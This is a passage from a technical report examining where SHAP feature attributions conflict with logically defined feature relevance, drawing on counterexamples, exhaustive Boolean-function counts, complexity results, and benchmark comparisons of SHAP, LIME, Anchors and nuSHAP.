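- π₄ = x₁ − 28α(1 − x₁) × max(0, x₂ − 1) if x₁ ≤ 1

At x₁ = 1 both lines give 1, so feature 1 again settles the output alone. The 4 and the 28 make the averages come out as required. If x₂ = 1 is known, the first line lifts the average output by α and the second leaves it alone. If nothing is known, the first line adds 3α/4 and the second takes away 7α/4. The worths are 1 − α for the empty set, 1 for feature 1, 1 + α for feature 2 and 1 for both. As in the two-feature table, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores α. (The 2026 overview sets α = 1/4 but gives the worths 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, which belong to α = 1/2. With α = 1/4, feature 2 scores 1/4.)

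The family is also Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than some constant C times the distance between two inputs. This holds because each piece of the formula has a bounded slope on the square, and the pieces meet without a jump. Researchers use Lipschitz continuity to limit how much a small change in the input can change the output, but it does not guarantee well-behaved explanations. Létoffé and colleagues do not calculate C. If distance means the sum of the changes in the two features, C is 1 + 28α, which is 8 for α = 1/4. Making α small brings C close to 1 and shrinks feature 2's score, but that score stays above zero and feature 1's stays at zero.

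At α = 0 the model is x₁, and feature 1 still scores zero because its value, 1, equals its average. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's formula for linear models gives zero to any feature whose value equals its average. So a relevant real-valued feature can score zero even in a very simple model. A defender can reasonably say that the score measures the effect of departing from the average. In π₄, however, the relevant feature scores zero while an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

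The last step is to extend the argument to smooth models, since π₄ has creases where its pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues argue that Shapley-value explanations can still fail for a model that is differentiable any chosen number of times. In a very narrow strip around the crease at x₁ = 1, they replace the function with polynomials in x₁. The polynomials match the function and its derivatives at the edges of the strip and keep the value 1 at x₁ = 1. They have enough freedom left to keep the average over the strip unchanged, which also keeps the worths unchanged. Létoffé and colleagues treat the other crease the same way. They present this as a rationale and leave out the full construction.

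The conclusion is right, and a single polynomial on the same square is enough to confirm it:

f = 1 + 3α(x₁ − 1)² × (1 − 6(x₂ − 1)²)

This example is not in their paper. When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 for every x₂. The average of (x₁ − 1)² is 1/3 and the average of the last bracket is −1, so the worth of the empty set is 1 − α. When only x₂ is fixed, at 1, the bracket equals 1 and the worth is 1 + α. The scores are again 0 and α, and for positive α feature 2 is irrelevant at any tolerance below 3α. The function is a polynomial, so it has derivatives of every order and is Lipschitz-continuous on a bounded square.

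### How the tolerance decides which features are relevant

For a regression model, relevance depends on the tolerance δ, the largest difference at which two outputs still count as the same. For π₃, Létoffé and colleagues take δ below 1/4 and state that an output is then similar to the instance's only when x₁ = 1. This is strictly true only for δ = 0. With δ = 0.2, for example, x₁ = 1.1 gives an output of 1.1, which is within the tolerance. Their conclusion still holds, because a single dissimilar output is enough to rule out a guarantee of similarity.

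They don't examine larger tolerances. The thresholds below are this report's own calculations from the formula for π₃. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output is either x₁, which lies between 1/2 and 3/2, or 2, so it is never more than 1 away from the instance's output. Fixing feature 2 alone therefore guarantees a similar output once δ reaches 1. With nothing fixed, the output can fall to −5/2, which is 3.5 away from the instance's output.

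| Tolerance | Abductive explanations | Relevant features | SHAP scores of features 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ below 1 | {1} | 1 | 0 and 1/2 |
| δ from 1 to just under 3.5 | {1} and {2} | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1/2 |
| δ of 3.5 or more | the empty set | none | 0 and 1/2 |

The complete reversal therefore holds for every δ below 1, a wider range than Létoffé and colleagues claim. For δ from 1 to 3.5, either feature alone guarantees the prediction, and both are relevant. By the logical standard, feature 2's non-zero score is no longer a mistake, but feature 1's zero still is. From 3.5 upwards, feature 1's zero is correct and feature 2's non-zero score is the mistake.

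A tolerance of 1 is a fifth of the model's output range, which is generous but not absurd for a rough forecast. In π₄ with a positive α, feature 2 becomes relevant at δ = 1 + 4α, which is 2 for α = 1/4 and again a fifth of the range. So for a regression model, the claim that SHAP gives credit to an irrelevant feature is incomplete without a value for δ. The SHAP score doesn't require choosing δ, which its defenders can count as an advantage. Its critics can reply that the score cannot reflect which differences in output matter to the user.

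### What the proofs assume about the inputs

These proofs all assume that the features are independent and all inputs are equally likely. Huang and Marques-Silva say that the uniform distribution suffices for their purposes, and neither they nor Létoffé and colleagues prove that the failures persist under other distributions.

Some of them persist as long as the features stay independent. In the recipe with g and h, the new feature's contributions keep their sign for any probabilities that allow each feature to take both values. In the two-copies recipe, the zero remains if each feature is as likely as its twin to be 1.

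The master switch's top rank is more fragile. Let q be the probability that the switch is on, and keep the other three features' probabilities at 1/2. The switch then scores 11(1 − q)/32, and each of the others scores −(11 + q)/96. At q = 1/2 these are the scores found above. When q exceeds 11/17 (about 0.65), the three relevant features outrank the switch in absolute value. The switch is still irrelevant, and its score is still non-zero unless q = 1.

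These scores are linear in q, which is an instance of a general result. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for independent yes-or-no features, the SHAP score is a polynomial in the features' probabilities, linear in each one separately. Its example is a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its three features is 1. The input is (0, 0, 0), and the first two features each have a probability of 1/2 of being 1. If the third feature's probability of being 1 is 3/4, it scores 0.25 and the others score 0.1875 each. If that probability is 1/4, the third feature scores about 0.08 and the others about 0.15 each, so the order reverses. On a real dataset, Cifuentes and colleagues found that most rankings varied with the distribution, even among the top three features.

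Independence also makes the conditional expectation in the definition of SHAP scores equivalent to Kernel SHAP's way of filling in missing features, so the critics' examples count against both versions of the score. The two versions use different inputs when features are correlated, as Kumar and colleagues illustrate. Learning one feature's value then also shifts the distribution of the others, and *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes how this shift affects the scores. The critics' proofs do not cover correlated features.

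## Exact scores across all small Boolean functions and on trained models

The proofs show that SHAP scores go wrong for some functions of every size, but their lower bounds give little idea of how many. For very small functions, a computer can check every case. Huang and Marques-Silva did this for Boolean functions of four features in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and Marques-Silva and Huang then repeated the count with a longer list of faults. They also compared exact scores with feature relevance on trained models.

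### Every function of four features

Four yes-or-no features allow 2⁴ = 16 inputs. A Boolean function gives each input a 0 or a 1, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 functions, compared with more than four billion for five features. Leaving out the two constant functions gives 65,534 functions with 16 instances each, or 1,048,544 instances in total. Marques-Silva and Huang treat all inputs as equally likely and compute the relevant features and SHAP scores for every instance from the function's truth table.

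They defined seven issues, I1 to I7, and later added I8. For each issue, the table gives their percentage of functions and the share of instances, calculated from their case counts.

| Issue | What happens | Functions with at least one case | Instances with the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 53% to 56% |
| I2 | An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
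| I3 | A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | up to 4.1% |
| I4 | I1 and I3 occur in the same instance | 3.96% | up to 0.55% |
| I5 | An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |
| I6 | An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores of the same sign | 55.03% | up to 10.5% |
| I7 | I2 occurs between two features whose scores have the same sign | 11.65% | up to 1.1% |
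| I8 | Every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one does not | none | none |

I8 is the complete reversal found in the college's first decision tree. In a Boolean function, it would need at least two relevant features that all score zero. No function of four features has such an instance.

I6 and I7 address a possible defence of Shapley values, that a user might tell irrelevant features from relevant ones by the sign of their scores. In the switch example, one of the I5 cases, the irrelevant switch has a positive score and the relevant features have negative ones. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the sign has no direct bearing on relevance, but their counts give the defence some support. Over half of all instances have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, but at most 10.5% have one that shares its sign with a relevant feature. The sign therefore usually separates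 the two groups in these small functions, though ranking features by absolute score discards it.

### Functions affected and predictions affected

The critics quote percentages of functions, and a function counts as affected if any one of its 16 instances shows the issue. The wrong ranking in I2 therefore affects 62% of functions but occurs in 105,184 instances, or one in ten. An affected function has 2.6 such instances on average. An irrelevant feature ranks first in 1,664 instances, about one in 630.

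Marques-Silva and Huang count 781,696 cases of I1, which would be 75% of all instances if each case were an instance. But only 585,472 instances (56%) have any irrelevant feature, as one can check by going through the possible sets of contrastive explanations. The I1 count must therefore be a count of features, with some instances contributing two or three. Counted this way, there are 816,384 irrelevant features, and SHAP gives 96% of them a non-zero score. The high percentage for I1 is therefore not an artefact of counting functions.

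Most of the wrong rankings are also close to correct. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the I2 cases need an average of 1.36 swaps to correct the order, and at most 3, so most need only one.

### Why a random function is a poor guide

Giving every Boolean function equal weight is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for the output at each input, so the output at one input carries no information about the output at its neighbours. Learning algorithms fit regularities, so a trained model tends to give similar inputs the same output and often depends on only a few features. But of the 65,536 Boolean functions of four features, 64,594 (98.6%) depend on all four.

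One might expect the coin-tossing to exaggerate the problem. For irrelevant features it does the opposite, because a random function of many features has hardly any. A feature is relevant if changing it alone changes the output, which has probability 1/2 in a random function. It is also relevant if changing it together with one other feature changes the output while neither change does so alone. For any given partner, the probability of avoiding this is 3/4. With n features, the probability that a feature is irrelevant is therefore at most

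1/2 × (3/4)ⁿ⁻¹

This is 21% for four features (the true figure is 19%), 3.8% for ten and 0.2% for twenty. A typical prediction of a random function with twenty features has no irrelevant feature that could outrank a relevant one. But that function has over a million inputs, so it would probably still have at least one affected instance, which is enough for it to count as an affected function. The percentages of functions and of instances therefore can't be carried over to larger models.

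### Circuits trained on benchmark data

Huang and Marques-Silva took six datasets with yes-or-no features and classes from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, a public collection. They trained a decision tree on each, restricted so that no path from root to leaf tests the same feature twice. They then converted the trees into a type of Boolean circuit for which SHAP scores can be computed exactly, and examined every possible input.

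| Dataset | Features | Instances | Instances where an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 16 (25.0%) |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 38 (59.4%) |
| threeOf9 | 9 | 512 | 290 (56.6%) |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 288 (56.3%) |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 10 | 1,024 | 32 (3.1%) |
| parity5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 331 (32.3%) |

Over all six, this happens in 995 of 3,200 instances, or 31%, three times the rate for the four-feature functions. One reason is that the trained models have many more irrelevant features. In the threeOf9 circuit, instances have an average of at least 4.6 irrelevant features out of nine, compared with fewer than 0.5 for a random function of nine features.

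The importance of these mistakes depends on where they occur in the ranking. Huang and Marques-Silva also checked the top two features for the circuits with six features, and the top three for the others. In mux6, mofn_3_7_10 and parity5+5, no misranked irrelevant feature ever reached these places, so someone who read only the top of the list would not have been misled by these errors. In corral, threeOf9 and xd6, one did in 25%, 31% and 46% of instances, respectively. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six circuits.

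An instance from the artificial dataset xd6 shows how irrelevant features can rank high. The dataset's rule outputs 1 if features 1 to 3 are all 1, or features 4 to 6, or features 7 to 9. In this instance only features 4 and 6 are 1, so the output is 0. Feature 5 is the only 0 in the middle group, which makes features 4 and 6 irrelevant, meaning that no minimal set of changes that turns the output into 1 includes them. SHAP ranks feature 5 first and features 4 and 6 next, ahead of six relevant features. Under the exact rule, features 4 and 6 each score more than twice as high in absolute value as any of those six.

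The ranking arises because knowing that feature 4 is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely as long as feature 5 is unknown, while knowing that feature 1 is 0 rules out only one of three ways to get a 1, each of which was already unlikely. But features 4 and 6 do not hold the prediction at 0, so looking at them would not help a user who wanted to know which features do.

The other datasets are also artificial, built from standard test functions such as parity, the multiplexer and "at least m of n features". The study therefore includes no models trained on real-world data.

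### Published trees and decision diagrams

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva studied models whose features can have more than two values, including two decision trees from earlier publications. One tree, from a 2020 paper on diagnosing meningitis, uses nine features of a patient, and the other is a textbook example that sorts ripe from unripe watermelons by six features. Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact scores for every possible input to both trees. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs to the meningitis tree (19.7%) and 82 of 486 inputs to the watermelon tree (16.9%).

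One of the 768 patients is over five, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The patient's age guarantees the prediction in combination with either the rural zone or the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are irrelevant, but their absence scores −0.143, while zone and vomiting score 0.045 each. Age comes first with 0.357. (Huang and Marques-Silva also describe neck stiffness as relevant here, but neither of the two abductive explanations they list contains it.)

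The same tree has two instances in which a relevant feature, the patient's zone, scores zero. These are the only such cases reported for a practical model. They are mild because the zone matters only in combination with age, seizures and headache, and the irrelevant features score less than 0.001.

The remaining models are ordered multi-valued decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can merge and features always come in the same order. Huang and Marques-Silva built one for each of five benchmark datasets: car, monk1, monk2, monk3 and a set of postoperative patients. They tested 200 random instances for each of the first four and all 66 patients for the fifth. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 22 of the 66 patients (33.3%). In the other four diagrams, this happened in 23 to 64 of the 200 instances (11.5% to 32%).

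The rates for models trained on data range from 3% to 59%, with most between 10% and 35%, so the disagreement also occurs outside hand-built tables. But the rates are less informative about practice than they may look. For the circuits and the two trees, they weight every combination of values equally, including combinations that no real patient would have. All the scores again assume equally likely inputs. An instance also counts if even one pair of features is misplaced anywhere in the ranking.

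### Why exact scores are available for these models

If the features are independent, SHAP scores don't require computing all 2ⁿ worths one by one. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, for any model, computing the scores is then as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

One half of this follows from efficiency: subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output for the instance gives its average output. For the other half, let each feature take the instance's value with probability p and otherwise follow its usual distribution. The features are still independent, and the expected output is

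Σ pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ Vₖ

where Vₖ is the total worth of all sets of k features. Computing the expected output for n + 1 different values of p gives n + 1 linear equations, enough to find every Vₖ. To score one feature, run this procedure on the other features twice, once with that feature fixed at the instance's value and once with it left free. The differences between the two sets of totals are all that the Shapley formula needs.

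For x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 1), each feature is 1 with probability (1 + p)/2, so the expected output is (1 + p)²/4, which is 1/4, 9/16 and 1 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. Solving the equations gives total worths of 1/4 for the empty set, 1 for the two single-feature sets together and 1 for the full set, which match the worths found earlier.

How fast one can compute the scores then depends on how fast one can compute an expected value. This is easy for a decision tree. One multiplies the probabilities along each path by the output at its leaf, then adds the results. The circuits in the experiments generalise decision trees. They are decomposable, meaning that the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature, so their probabilities multiply. They are also deterministic, meaning that at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time, so their probabilities add. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations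 over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for such circuits, which also covers decision trees and several kinds of binary decision diagram. Multi-valued diagrams have the same two properties, so Huang and Marques-Silva could extend the algorithm to them.

The restriction on OR gates is essential. A formula in disjunctive normal form is an OR of ANDs, and several of the ANDs can be true together, so adding their probabilities counts some inputs more than once. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas et al., 2021) proves that computing SHAP scores for these formulas is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the inputs that make a formula true. Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient randomised method can guarantee an estimate within a chosen percentage of the true score. Even without negations, no polynomial-time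 algorithm can always tell which of two features has the smaller score. Sampling can still bound the absolute error, but a correct ranking, which is what most users want, may be infeasible to compute for such formulas.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant is easy for decision trees, but Huang and Marques-Silva point out that it is NP-complete for deterministic and decomposable circuits. A score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would decide relevance, so it cannot be computed in polynomial time for these circuits unless P = NP, whereas the SHAP score can.

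### Where the border runs now

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) studies how hard the score is to compute for more models and in three versions. Conditional SHAP follows the definition, interventional SHAP fills in unknown features as Kernel SHAP does, and baseline SHAP fills them in with fixed reference values. The interventional and baseline versions have polynomial-time algorithms for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles used for regression. This holds even for correlated features if they follow a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features.

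All three versions are intractable for neural networks and for tree ensembles used as classifiers, such as random forests and XGBoost models, even with independent features or a uniform distribution. Tree ensembles used for regression differ because of linearity. They add up the outputs of their trees, so one can score each tree separately and add the scores. A classifier turns the total into a vote, so adding the trees' scores does not give the classifier's score.

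The same split appears in much simpler models. An additive model is a sum of functions that each use one feature. If it predicts a number and the features are independent, a feature's score is its own term minus that term's average. A classifier compares the sum with a threshold, which makes the features interact. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) compares several types of explanation for such models and finds that SHAP is the only one whose computational complexity differs between regression and classification. The complexity also varies with the type of function and whether the inputs are discrete or continuous.

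Switching to another formula from game theory does not necessarily help. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that the link with expected values holds for other power indices as well as SHAP, although some indices may be easier to compute than the expected value. There is also no reason to think that a version of the score that is easier to compute would agree better with relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva report that in their initial experiments baseline scores produced far more issues on Boolean classifiers than the standard definition, though they give no figures.

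These results explain why the exact comparisons stop at models with ten features or fewer. Huang and Marques-Silva consider it completely unrealistic to obtain exact scores for the complex classifiers used in practice, so these studies do not show how often the exact scores of a large random forest or neural network would misrank its features.

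## Experiments comparing LIME and SHAP output with exact references

The studies of exact SHAP scores don't test the software, and most users see only the software's output. Comparing the SHAP tool's output with exact SHAP scores measures only its estimation error, while comparing it with abductive explanations, which are based on logic, also includes any disagreement between the exact scores and those explanations.

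### The SHAP tool against exact SHAP scores

Huang and Marques-Silva first set out to measure the SHAP tool's accuracy, and turned to relevance only after seeing the results. They tested the tool on six circuits with six to ten features, and later used the same circuits to compare exact scores with relevance. For each circuit, they drew inputs uniformly at random and gave them to the tool as its data, so that its scores and the exact scores were based on the same assumption about the inputs.

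The tool's scores never equalled the exact ones, as expected of estimates. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore compared the rankings, counting how many pairs of features the tool put in the wrong order for each of the 3,200 instances. The medians below come from their cumulative counts, which only narrow each median to a range.

| Dataset | Pairs of features | Instances with no wrong pair | Median number of wrong pairs | Expected from a random order |
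|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 15 | 0 of 64 | 3 to 4 | 7.5 |
| mux6 | 15 | 50 of 64 | 0 | 7.5 |
| threeOf9 | 36 | 63 of 512 | 1 to 2 | 18 |
| xd6 | 36 | 0 of 512 | 5 to 8 | 18 |
| mofn_3_7_10 | 45 | 0 of 1,024 | 9 to 12 | 22.5 |
| parity5+5 | 45 | 0 of 1,024 | 5 to 8 | 22.5 |

The tool reproduced the full exact order in 113 instances, or 3.5%. More than 70% of instances had over four wrong pairs, and close to 30% had over eight. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that the tool captures neither the exact scores nor their order. But a perfect match is a strict test, since one wrong pair out of 45 fails it. On every dataset, the tool typically made at most about half as many errors as a random order would.

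Ties may also account for some of the errors. In the xd6 instance from the previous section, only features 4 and 6 are 1. Under the dataset's rule, features 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 have identical exact scores, and so do features 4 and 6, which makes 16 tied pairs out of 36. The tool averages over a random sample, so it will almost always give tied features slightly different scores. If the comparison lists tied features in some fixed order, the tool's ranking will differ from that order in about eight of the 16 pairs, even if it has no errors that matter. Those eight pairs alone would reach the top of the range for the median xd6 instance.

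Huang and Marques-Silva repeated their relevance check on the tool's own scores, which contain sampling error, and again found logically irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones.

SHAP's developers claimed in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) to have exact algorithms for tree models whose running time grows as TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the maximum depth. Huang and Marques-Silva mention in a footnote that other researchers have since shown that a 2020 tree algorithm by SHAP's developers is unsound.

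TreeSHAP can give the wrong score when features are correlated. Let f = x₁ AND x₂, and suppose that (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the training data and the two mixed inputs 10% each. At (1, 1), both features have an exact score of 0.3, whether one fills in a missing feature conditionally or independently. Suppose a tree tests x₁ first. If only x₂ = 1 is known, TreeSHAP weights the branches for x₁ by their share of all examples and gets 0.5. If only x₁ = 1 is known, it weights the branches for x₂ by their share of the examples with x₁ = 1 and gets 0.8. Feature 1 then scores 0.45 and feature 2 scores 0.15. A tree that tests x₂ first computes the same function but gives the opposite ranking.

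### Early checks of LIME and Anchors

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested LIME and Anchors on boosted trees trained on five datasets. Anchors is a tool by LIME's developers that gives a short rule instead of scores. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees.

Ignatiev and colleagues check an explanation by translating the model into logical constraints, with a true-or-false variable for each feature, a number for each tree's output and a sum for each class. A solver then looks for an input that agrees with the explanation but gets a different class. If it finds one, they call the explanation optimistic. If a feature can be removed and the remaining features still guarantee the class, they call the explanation pessimistic.

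One of the tested models classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors produced the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. But a toad in the dataset also meets all four conditions, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. An explanation that guarantees the prediction needs six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

On two of the five datasets, Anchors was optimistic for more than 99% of instances, and on two others for more than 80%. LIME was often more pessimistic than Anchors, but neither tool was consistently less optimistic than the other. An explanation counts as optimistic if it has at least one exception among all possible inputs, so these percentages don't measure how often a rule fails on the inputs a user is likely to meet. Anchors looks for rules that hold for a large share of sampled inputs, and a rule can meet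 that standard and still fail the solver's test.

Some of the exceptions may also be impossible. In an example from *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), a model predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is listed as "not in family", and changing his status to "married" would change the prediction. But every man listed as "not in family" in the data is separated, so a realistic change would have to alter his relationship too. The contrastive explanation therefore grows from {status} to {status, relationship}.

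Excluding impossible inputs can make a failed guarantee valid, but never the reverse, because it only removes potential counterexamples. It can also change which features are relevant. An example in the paper uses the input (1, 1, 0) and a model that outputs 1 if at least two of the features a, b and c are 1. If all inputs are possible, the only abductive explanation is {a, b}, so c is irrelevant. If c = 0 occurs only when a and b are both 1, then c = 0 guarantees the prediction by itself, so c is relevant. A validation test that includes every combination of values can therefore give the wrong result for a tool whose user cares only about realistic inputs.

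### LIME and SHAP against formal feature attribution

An abductive explanation is a set of features, so comparing it with a ranking requires turning the sets into scores. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) defines a feature's formal feature attribution (FFA) as the share of an instance's abductive explanations that contain it. In the paper's opening example, a boosted tree predicts a low income for one person, and the abductive explanations are {education, hours worked} and {education, marital status}. Education therefore has an FFA of 1, hours worked and marital status each have 1/2, and every other feature has 0. Neither LIME nor SHAP gave education the highest score, and both gave weight to the relationship feature, which is irrelevant because it appears in neither explanation.

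They then compared LIME and SHAP with FFA on boosted trees trained on 11 tabular datasets and on small versions of three image datasets, ignoring the signs of the tools' scores. For full-size images they could not list every abductive explanation, so they used the FFA estimate after two hours of computing as the reference. They explained every test instance in the tabular data and 15 images from each image dataset.

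They measured agreement with Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap. Kendall's tau compares every pair of features and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), with 0 expected from a random order. Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top-ranked features. The table gives the lowest and highest dataset averages.

| Data | Kendall's tau, LIME | Kendall's tau, SHAP | Overlap, LIME | Overlap, SHAP |
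|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tabular datasets | −0.36 to 0.22 | −0.39 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| 3 image datasets, 10 × 10 pixels | −0.33 to −0.02 | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.37 to 0.58 |
| 3 image datasets, 28 × 28 pixels | −0.80 to −0.66 | 0.24 to 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.23 to 0.40 |

On tabular data, LIME and SHAP do about equally well, and neither closely matches the FFA ranking over the full list of features. On images, SHAP is clearly closer to FFA than LIME is. Yu and colleagues also tested two logistic regression models that predict whether a change to a program will introduce a defect. For these models, Kendall's tau between the FFA ranking and each tool's ranking was between −0.13 and 0.05.

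The low values of Kendall's tau need careful interpretation because FFA gives every irrelevant feature a score of exactly 0. The order among those features is meaningless, so a measure that uses the full list needs a rule for handling the ties. LIME's value of −0.80 is especially odd because it would mean that LIME orders about nine out of ten pairs of pixels the wrong way round, while random guessing would get only about half wrong. Ties among pixels that appear in no explanation are one possible cause.

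Yu and colleagues also measured the total gap between the scores after scaling them to lie between 0 and 1. For SHAP on the adult income data, the gap was 4.47 over 12 features, an average of 0.37 per feature. Part of this gap comes from scale, because FFA can give several features the full score of 1, which happens whenever they all occur in every explanation.

Their own conclusion is conditional. If one accepts FFA as the correct measure of attribution, then LIME and SHAP are poor approximations of it.

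### The nuSHAP experiments

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) compared the SHAP tool with nuSHAP, their own tool for estimating corrected SHAP scores. The corrected scores are based on giving each set of features a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The experiments used eleven datasets and five types of model, with 50 random test instances from each tabular dataset and 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues summarise the same experiments in their 2026 overview.

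The experiments used the SHAP tool's exact method for the four datasets with the fewest features, a permutation-based method for the next three, and a sampling method for the rest. Marques-Silva and colleagues recorded every input the SHAP tool generated and gave the same inputs to nuSHAP. nuSHAP treats a set of features as guaranteeing the prediction if every recorded input that matches the instance on those features gets the same prediction as the instance. Checking only the recorded inputs is fast, but the guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs.

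To compare the two rankings, they used rank-biased overlap with persistence 0.5 and depth 5. The depth is the number of places compared, and the persistence sets how slowly the weights fall from one depth to the next. Let A_d be the share of the top d features that the two lists have in common. The overlap is then

A₁/2 + A₂/4 + A₃/8 + A₄/16 + A₅/32

They compared nuSHAP's order with two SHAP orders, one by signed score and one by absolute score. The last column below is the average overlap between a random order and any fixed list, calculated from the formula.

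| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap, signed | Mean overlap, absolute | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| corral | logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| iris | decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| connect_4 | nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
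| spectf | nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| clean1 | boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| dna | boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | neural network | 784 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Comparing absolute scores is fairer, because nuSHAP's scores are never negative and ranking by signed score would put a feature with a strongly negative SHAP score at the bottom of the list. The difference is largest for dna, where ignoring the signs raises the mean overlap from 0.17 to 0.43.

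### Is there "essentially no correlation"?

Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' scores, and the 2026 overview repeats this. They add that SHAP's output was misleading in almost all of the tests. Their figures support the claim of no correlation for MNIST and nearly support it for coil2000, where a few matching instances could account for the whole difference from chance. On the other nine datasets, the mean overlap is well above what a random order would give.

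They also find it surprising that the overlap is never 1, but even identical lists can't reach 1 if the calculation stops at depth 5, as the formula does. The weights add up to 31/32 (0.97), or 15/16 (0.94) for iris, which has four features. The highest reported overlaps are also 0.97 for corral and mux6 and 0.94 for iris. If the software applied the formula without rescaling, the two tools ranked the features identically for at least one instance in each of these datasets.

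An overlap score also depends heavily on whether the top features match. Two lists score at least 0.69 if they share a top feature, even if they have nothing else in common, and at most 0.47 if they don't, even if they differ only by swapping the first two. The mean of 0.84 for iris therefore implies that the tools chose the same top feature in at least about four out of five instances. For connect_4, spectf and clean1, the means for absolute scores imply different top features in at least seven out of ten instances, which would matter to someone who reads only the top of the list.

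*Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) gives a rough idea of what counts as a low overlap. It compares SHAP's explainer for trees with TreeInterpreter, which also scores the features of tree models. The median overlap was 0.65 for the top five features and 0.61 for the top three, so methods with closely related aims can fall well short of full agreement. In the nuSHAP experiments, only iris and mux6 have means above 0.65, although a different choice of weights could shift any of these values.

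### Ties, samples and small scores

nuSHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of exactly zero. If fewer than five features have non-zero scores, the remaining places in its top five go to tied features in an arbitrary order, such as their order in the data file. In the first college tree, honors status is the only relevant feature, so second and third place would mean nothing.

Suppose only one of 85 features has a non-zero nuSHAP score, and SHAP also ranks it first. The overlap should then be near 1 if it is meant to measure agreement on the features that matter. But the other four places in nuSHAP's top five are arbitrary, and if SHAP fills them with different features, the overlap is 0.69, exactly the highest reported for coil2000. Ties can also raise the overlap if both tools leave the same unused features in file order. They can't explain the lowest overlaps unless nuSHAP's first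 place is also a tie. Comparing only the features with non-zero nuSHAP scores would remove most of this noise.

The recorded inputs cover some models much better than others. For corral and mux6, nuSHAP used an average of about 64 inputs, and six yes-or-no features allow exactly 64, so its guarantees hold for practically the whole model. The SHAP tool also used its exact method on these two datasets, so estimation error should be small for both tools. The mean overlaps of 0.50 and 0.69 are therefore the best evidence in these experiments of how much the two definitions disagree. The mux6 result fits the earlier finding on exact scores, where irrelevant features often outranked relevant ones but never reached the top two places.

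For MNIST, nuSHAP used about 2,900 inputs to represent images of 784 pixels. A few pixels may be enough to rule out every recorded image with a different prediction, even if many unrecorded images would get one. The scores for each instance also add up to 1, so the average pixel gets only 0.0013. Marques-Silva and colleagues set the estimation to bring a score within 0.0015 of its true value with a probability of 98.5%. Unless a few pixels account for most of the total, this margin is too wide to rank the pixels reliably. An overlap of zero on MNIST could therefore reflect uncertainty in nuSHAP's ranking as well as a fault in SHAP's.

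nuSHAP ran faster than SHAP on six of the eleven datasets, including MNIST (49 seconds per instance compared with 281), coil2000 (1.7 compared with 28) and dna (4.5 compared with 23). SHAP was faster on the other five, where it took less than a second and nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 2.9 seconds. But nuSHAP started with inputs that the SHAP tool had already generated. If the times leave out generating those inputs and running the model on them, they understate how long nuSHAP would take on its own.

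### When the logical references disagree

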